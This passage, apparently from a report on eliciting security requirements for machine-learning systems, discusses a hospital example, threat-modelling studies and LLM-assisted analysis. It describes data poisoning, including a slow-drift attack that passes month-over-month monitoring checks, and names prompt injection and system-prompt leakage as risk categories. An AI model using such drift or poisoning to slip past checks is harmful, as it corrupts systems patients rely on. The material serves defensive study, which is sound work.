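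The usual argument for starting early is that mistakes cost more to fix later. Briand and colleagues rely on it when they say that inspections catch defects before they lead to expensive rework, but they give no figures. Alenezi reviewed evidence on building data engineering into software development more generally, and concludes that the direction of the change is well established but its size is poorly quantified. Neither supports a specific figure for how much more it costs to find a security requirement late in a learned system.

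A better argument is that some omissions cannot be repaired later. If the hospital forgets to restrict who may read the weights, an administrator can correct this in an afternoon, though that won't undo a theft that has already happened. If it forgets to record who set each label, nobody can work out two years later who set each of 100,000 labels, and a labeller's false entries may be impossible to separate from honest ones. Choosing a network small enough for a verifier is between these two in difficulty, because changing the network means training again and repeating the clinical tests. The hospital can therefore settle provenance and consent before it collects any data, limits on the network's size before training, and most permissions before the system goes live.

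### The case for iteration

Other developers treat requirements as tests to run. In evaluation-led development, the team keeps its test data and thresholds under version control, like code, and runs the tests throughout the system's life. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes a four-phase loop in which the team defines what counts as acceptable in testable terms, tests the system, diagnoses the failures, and fixes them. The team reruns the tests whenever it changes the prompt or model.

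This conflicts less with early requirements than it may seem to, because the tests are written before the system they test. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) adapts a practice from ordinary programming, in which programmers write a test, watch it fail, and then write code until it passes. For a learned system, training replaces some of the coding. A practitioner interviewed for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) also wanted the evaluation "tooling in place before you start creating the functionality". The disagreement is over whether the requirements may change afterwards.

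There is little evidence yet on how much the approach helps. The paper on acceptance tests proposes an experiment to compare the approach with writing prompts first or adding benchmarks at the end.

Security adds two difficulties. Developers who run the same attacks after every change will gradually fit the system to those attacks, and a real attacker is under no obligation to use them. The hospital should therefore keep some attacks from the developers and replace the rest regularly. It also needs to guard the thresholds. Alenezi expresses the aim of maintenance as a condition that must hold at all times:

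for every time t, cₜ ∈ A(Sₜ)

cₜ is the configuration in use at time t, including code, data and weights. Sₜ is the specification at that time, and A(Sₜ) is the set of configurations that meet it. The specification depends on time because it must also change, for instance when patients or laws do. But a team under pressure could also satisfy the condition by lowering a threshold. The hospital should require written approval from someone who is not responsible for the release date before anyone relaxes a security threshold.

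### What to repeat at each retraining

The configuration can also become unacceptable even if nobody changes it, because patients change or attackers learn more. So the hospital has to repeat part of the analysis, and if it retrains every month, it can't feasibly repeat all of it. Before each retraining, somebody uses the recorded reasons as a checklist and marks any that are no longer true. A new source of data means reviewing the cells for training data again, and a new supplier means reviewing those for the weights. The automatic evaluations run every time.

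Zhang and colleagues would also have the team check new data for poisoning before retraining and keep old versions of the model in case it has to go back. They warn that attackers can exploit the gradual change, or drift, that monitoring systems expect, by shifting the data slowly. Suppose the hospital accepts each month's readings if their average is within 2 per cent of the previous month's. Someone who raises the average by the full 2 per cent every month will have raised it by

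1.02¹² − 1 ≈ 27 per cent

after a year without failing a single check. The requirement should therefore compare new data with a fixed reference set as well as with last month's, and a clinician should have to approve any change to the reference.

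## How much elicitation misses in practice

To count the threats a team missed, researchers need a list of the threats it should have found. Nobody has a complete list for a real system, so studies use a substitute, such as a published catalogue or a set of weaknesses that programmers deliberately built into an application. If the team misses a threat that isn't in the substitute, the study doesn't count it.

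### Students using STRIDE

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen report the most detailed measurement in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*. Over three years, they observed 57 master's students using STRIDE on a digital publishing system for newspapers. The system had no security mechanisms in the first two years, but in the third the teams first added authentication and access controls.

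| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 4 |
| Average elements in the data flow diagram | 14 | 47 |
| Correct threats found per hour, without writing them up | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Share of reported threats that were correct | 81% | 76% |
| Share of applicable threats that the team found | 36% | 31% |

In the first two years, the average team reported 21 correct threats and five incorrect ones, and overlooked 39. One team found 53 of 55 applicable threats, while another found eight of 60. With only ten teams and so much variation, the average share of threats found by similar students could plausibly be between about 18 and 54 per cent.

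The number of correct threats a team found was unrelated to the hours it spent. The students seemed unaware of how much they had missed. Most rated the work as easy or of normal difficulty, and the teams that rated it harder tended to find more threats. A hospital should not take its analysts' confidence as a sign that they have found all the threats.

The study checked each team's threats against STRIDE's own attack trees. Two of the researchers decided which branches applied to the system and counted those each team had missed. A threat counted as correct only if it matched a branch, so a real attack that a student found outside the trees would have counted as an error. Because the trees describe attacks on ordinary software, the study cannot show how many learning-specific threats a team would miss. It also gave every branch equal weight, so some of the missed threats may have been trivial.

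The third year is a rare case that covers requirements as well as threats. The four teams wrote requirements for authentication and access before and after using STRIDE. At first every team neglected authentication, although the assignment asked for it, and their access rules covered creating and updating information but never deleting it. After the STRIDE analysis they added hard-to-guess credentials, sessions that time out, and a way for customers to check that they had reached the genuine system. Some of the new requirements, such as input validation, were closer to design decisions. No comparison group revised its requirements without STRIDE, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look.

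The order of the work may not matter much. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared going through a diagram element by element and interaction by interaction, and found no significant difference in precision or productivity.

### Three AI-aware methods on one company's system

In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three methods designed for AI to a small company's product. The product reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports, using language models from an outside provider for part of the work. The researchers analyzed only four processes that involve these models, along with the data flows to and from them.

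The first method, the AI-as-a-Service framework, lists STRIDE threats for groups of assets. The second is ADMIn, and the third, ThreatFinderAI, is a software tool that draws on ATLAS and the OWASP AI Exchange. The researchers scored each method against OWASP's top ten risks for language models. For each risk, the table gives the number of processes and flows where each method found a threat.

| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
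|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | None | 4 processes | 4 processes |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 4 processes | 3 flows | 4 processes, 3 flows |
| Supply chain | None | None | None |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 processes, 5 flows | 4 processes, 5 flows | 8 flows |
| Improper output handling (other software trusts what the model writes) | None | None | None |
| Excessive agency | None | None | None |
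| Leakage of the developer's hidden instructions | None | None | None |
| Weaknesses in vectors and embeddings | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Misinformation | None | None | None |
| Unbounded consumption of computing resources | 2 processes | 2 processes | 2 processes |
| **Categories found, out of nine** | **3** | **4** | **4** |

All three methods missed the same five categories, so combining them would not have caught any of the five. One is excessive agency, which OWASP's 2026 list ranks third. Another is the supply chain, even though the company depends on someone else's model. A third, improper output handling, closely resembles an old web application problem in which one program trusts text from another without checking it. An analyst who relied only on AI-aware methods could therefore miss classical requirements too.

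These scores may be too generous or too harsh. A method got credit for a whole category if it found even one threat there. The AI-as-a-Service framework got credit for poisoning although its list does not name data poisoning, because an analyst could reach it through tampering. But the researchers left out doubtful matches, and supply-chain threats may appear more readily in parts of the system they did not analyse. The scores also come from only one system, which the researchers analysed themselves.

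Seven members of the company's development team then read a report on the results and rated the methods. They gave ThreatFinderAI the highest average rating on all seven questions, including how well it found threats specific to generative AI and how little effort it would take. Every method got its lowest rating for threats that arise from how people use the system. The developers most valued the warnings about prompt injection, data poisoning and leaks of sensitive information. One wrote that the team would not have caught the risk of leaks through cloud services on its own.

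That remark is useful evidence of an omission because it comes from someone who knows the system well. The ratings are weaker evidence because the developers had not used any of the methods. The report they read also included the coverage scores, so their opinions may partly repeat what Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues told them.

### Whether reviewers notice what is missing

The hospital could ask a second group to check its analysts' list, as Jaal did with four experts. To study which documents help with checking, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, gave 98 students in two countries a list of real and invented threats and measured how well they told them apart. When the students also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages, adding a data flow diagram made no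 significant difference. The students still considered the data flow diagram more useful in that situation.

Recognising an invented threat is a different skill from noticing a missing one. The experiment is relevant to omissions mainly because a reviewer who wrongly rejects a real threat removes it from the list, along with the reason for a requirement.

*Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* describes a related experiment, with a pilot on 41 students and a plan to repeat it with practitioners. Participants judge threats to two common software tasks with a data flow diagram, a language model's advice, both or neither. Half the threats are bogus. One of these is that an outsider with no privileges could put code into a GitHub repository, which the site's protection rules can prevent. The researchers expected people who trusted the model's first answer to accept more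 bogus threats.

Neither design has anyone add missing threats to the list. Researchers could use much the same materials to test whether reviewers can find missing threats, by deleting five real ones and counting how many the reviewers put back. Until somebody does, the hospital has little basis for choosing documents that would help its reviewers find gaps.

### Attacks missing from a catalogue

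A catalogue can also have gaps. Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, compared ATLAS with attacks recorded elsewhere. They report a total of 89 scenarios, although their listed sources add up to 88.

| Source | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| ATLAS | 15 |
| AI Incident Database | 60 |
| Research literature | 13 |

ATLAS therefore supplied about one scenario in six. This ratio doesn't measure the share of possible attacks that ATLAS had missed, because several incidents can involve the same technique and some of the 60 incidents may have been failures or misuse rather than deliberate attacks on a model. But Tidjon and Khomh extracted techniques that ATLAS had not documented, so the catalogue was incomplete at the time. ATLAS has grown so much since then that the 2022 comparison is a poor guide to the size of any gap today.

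In a study of 854 software repositories for machine learning, the most frequent vulnerabilities were denial of service and buffer overflow, an old type of bug in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for its data. The components responsible for the most severe vulnerabilities included the pickle format for saving models and log4j, an ordinary logging library. An analyst who used a catalogue only to look for attacks on learning would miss all of these.

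### What practitioners overlook

Interviews and surveys can show which threats come to mind when nobody supplies a method. Earlier studies found low awareness of attacks on learning. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, summarise three of them:

- Kumar and others, a different team from the one behind ADMIn, interviewed 28 organisations. Most machine learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure learned systems.
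- Boenisch and others studied 72 practitioners and found low awareness of security and privacy threats, because functionality came first.
- Mink and others interviewed 21 people and identified lack of exposure to such attacks, and to tools for dealing with them, as a key obstacle.

Bieringer and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners at European start-ups with fewer than 200 employees, for about 40 minutes each. The participants described a project, drew its machine learning pipeline and discussed possible threats. The interviewers showed them examples of attacks only after that, so the first answers reflect what the participants thought of on their own.

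Participants often mixed the two kinds of threat, sometimes starting a sentence with evasion and ending it with cryptographic keys. They knew few learning-specific attacks well, although 12 of the 14 who completed the questionnaire had attended lectures or seminars on machine learning. Thirteen of the 14 listed performance among their company's goals for AI, but only six listed security.

Developers can mix up the categories without missing a requirement. If a developer calls evasion an encryption problem but still writes down that the model must withstand altered readings, the mistake does the hospital no harm. But the wrong label can lead to the wrong control. In the interviews, many participants described whole workflows, sometimes with several models, whereas academic studies usually isolate one model. That broader view could help them notice faults in the code between models.

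The interviewers stopped recruiting because no new topics had come up after the eighth interview. This is a normal stopping rule for qualitative research, but it does not show that the list of threats was complete, since all 15 participants could have overlooked the same attack. Two large multinational companies also declined to take part, so the results may not apply to organisations with their own security departments.

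Kakkad and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals, most of whom had worked in both security and machine learning. The eight with neural network experience chose the description that best fitted an attack on a neural network. Five chose poisoning, two chose altered inputs and one chose extracting information from the model. All three answers are reasonable, and choosing one does not mean a person has forgotten the others.

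Seven of the eight had worked with convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, but only four of the eight thought these networks might have security issues. At least three people who had used them therefore reported no concern, despite the risk of evasion.

Some of the professionals also failed to distinguish classical from learning-specific security when they proposed remedies. One recommended encrypting data to make it tamper-proof, which would not stop a labeller from entering false labels through an authorised account. Others suggested basic security hygiene, which would help with classical requirements but not with evasion. When asked about STRIDE, the group worried most about information disclosure and tampering, and least about denial of service and elevation of privilege. Denial of service was also the category in which Scandariato's students overlooked the most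 threats.

Kakkad and colleagues report that concern about attacks on learning went with a background in security, but not with one in machine learning. The sample is too small to establish this. They ran six tests on 12 people. If they had corrected for the number of tests, the usual 5 per cent threshold would have become

0.05 / 6 ≈ 0.008

and neither security result (0.017 and 0.035) would have passed. Only one of the two results for privacy, at 0.001, would have. One of the machine learning results, at 0.056, was hardly different from the security result at 0.035. It is plausible that data scientists without security training overlook more attacks, but these numbers cannot confirm it.

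The same paper includes a survey of 15 students, nearly all of whom had taken part in security competitions. Nine had learned about cryptography that way and nine about attacks on websites, but only one had learned about attacks on machine learning. The students then tried two exercises, one of which required them to poison a shop's chatbot so that it misclassified orders. Afterwards, more of them disagreed with the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated. The study did not test whether they could now find more threats in a new system.

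### Language models as analysts

A hospital short of security experts might ask a language model for requirements. In *Using LLMs to Elicit Security Requirements for Service-Oriented Cyber Ranges*, Takaronis, Kollarou and colleagues (2026) tried this with five models in April for a cyber range, a simulated network where people practise attack and defence. Each model received seven security objectives, the needs of eight stakeholder groups and a description of the architecture, and answered a single query. The five lists contained 84 requirements in total, which the researchers merged into 27.

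| Model | Requirements produced | Final requirements that only this model proposed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 4 |
| Sonar | 20 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 14 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 10 | 0 |

All five models proposed core requirements such as authentication, confidentiality and monitoring, but only Gemini proposed requirements for patching and managing secret keys, so a team using the other four would have missed both. A third of the requirements on the final list were each proposed by only one model, which suggests that a sixth model would probably have added one or two more.

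Five experts rated every requirement, which gave 135 ratings for each criterion.

| Criterion | Ratings that agreed |
|---|---|
| Necessary | 98.5% |
| Clear | 87.4% |
| Complete | 85.2% |
| Feasible | 78.5% |
| Testable | 44.4% |

"Complete" here describes the wording of a single requirement. The experts had no reference list against which to count missing requirements, so the study did not measure omissions. Takaronis and colleagues consider the set reasonably complete because it covers their objectives and stakeholder needs, but that makes it complete, at best, only relative to those objectives and needs.

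Their procedure also shows how a gap in a list of objectives can cause a gap in the requirements. The model Kimi proposed a requirement for availability. The researchers discarded it under their rule for merging the lists because none of their seven objectives mentioned availability. Yet keeping a training platform running seems an obvious goal. A hospital should treat any requirement that matches no objective as a reason to check its objectives.

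The low score for testability also matters, because analysts can find a threat without writing a testable requirement for it. If the hospital's analysts found 60 per cent of the threats and wrote testable requirements for half of those, only 30 per cent of all the threats would be covered by a testable requirement. Some of the models' requirements also prescribe controls, such as encrypting the platform's communications with a named protocol. The cyber range had no learned component, so the study provides no evidence about learning-specific requirements.

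Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, measured omissions using two applications deliberately made vulnerable for training. They compared Microsoft's STRIDE-based threat modelling tool with their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which uses GPT-5. Both tools received diagrams and descriptions but not the list of known vulnerabilities. An expert counted a vulnerability as found if at least one reported threat described it or the condition that made it possible.

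The larger application is a bank with an AI customer service assistant and 63 known vulnerabilities.

| Tool and input | Vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool | 35 (56%) |
| ThreMoLIA with a data flow diagram | 46 (73%) |
| ThreMoLIA with some project documents | 54 (86%) |
| ThreMoLIA with more documents | 52 (83%) |
| The last two results combined | 58 (92%) |

Ten of the 63 vulnerabilities concerned the AI assistant, and Microsoft's tool missed all of them. It found 35 of the other 53, or about two-thirds. The best ThreMoLIA configurations found all ten. On the smaller application, a cloud system with seven known vulnerabilities, ThreMoLIA found all seven and Microsoft's tool found four.

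The comparison probably overstates ThreMoLIA's performance. A long list of threats has more chances to match a vulnerability, and the score does not penalise irrelevant ones. GPT-5 may also have seen these public applications during training. The researchers renamed them to reduce that risk, but a model could still recognise a familiar design. The developers of one of the tools ran the comparison, and it covered only two applications. Even so, these problems do not easily explain why Microsoft's tool missed every AI vulnerability. A hospital that used only a classical tool should expect large gaps in its learning-specific requirements. The AI vulnerabilities in this test belonged to a chatbot, so it is still unknown how well a language model would do with a network that predicts patient deterioration.

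These results also allow a check on capture–recapture, the method of estimating what two analysts have both missed. Take the two ThreMoLIA results with project documents as the two analysts. They found 54 and 52 vulnerabilities, and 58 together, so they had 48 in common. The estimated total is

(54 × 52) / 48 = 58.5

The formula estimated that the two runs together had missed about half a vulnerability, but they had missed five known ones. The estimate was too low because both runs used the same model and tended to miss the same things. A hospital that ran the tool twice and trusted the formula would have stopped looking before it found those five.
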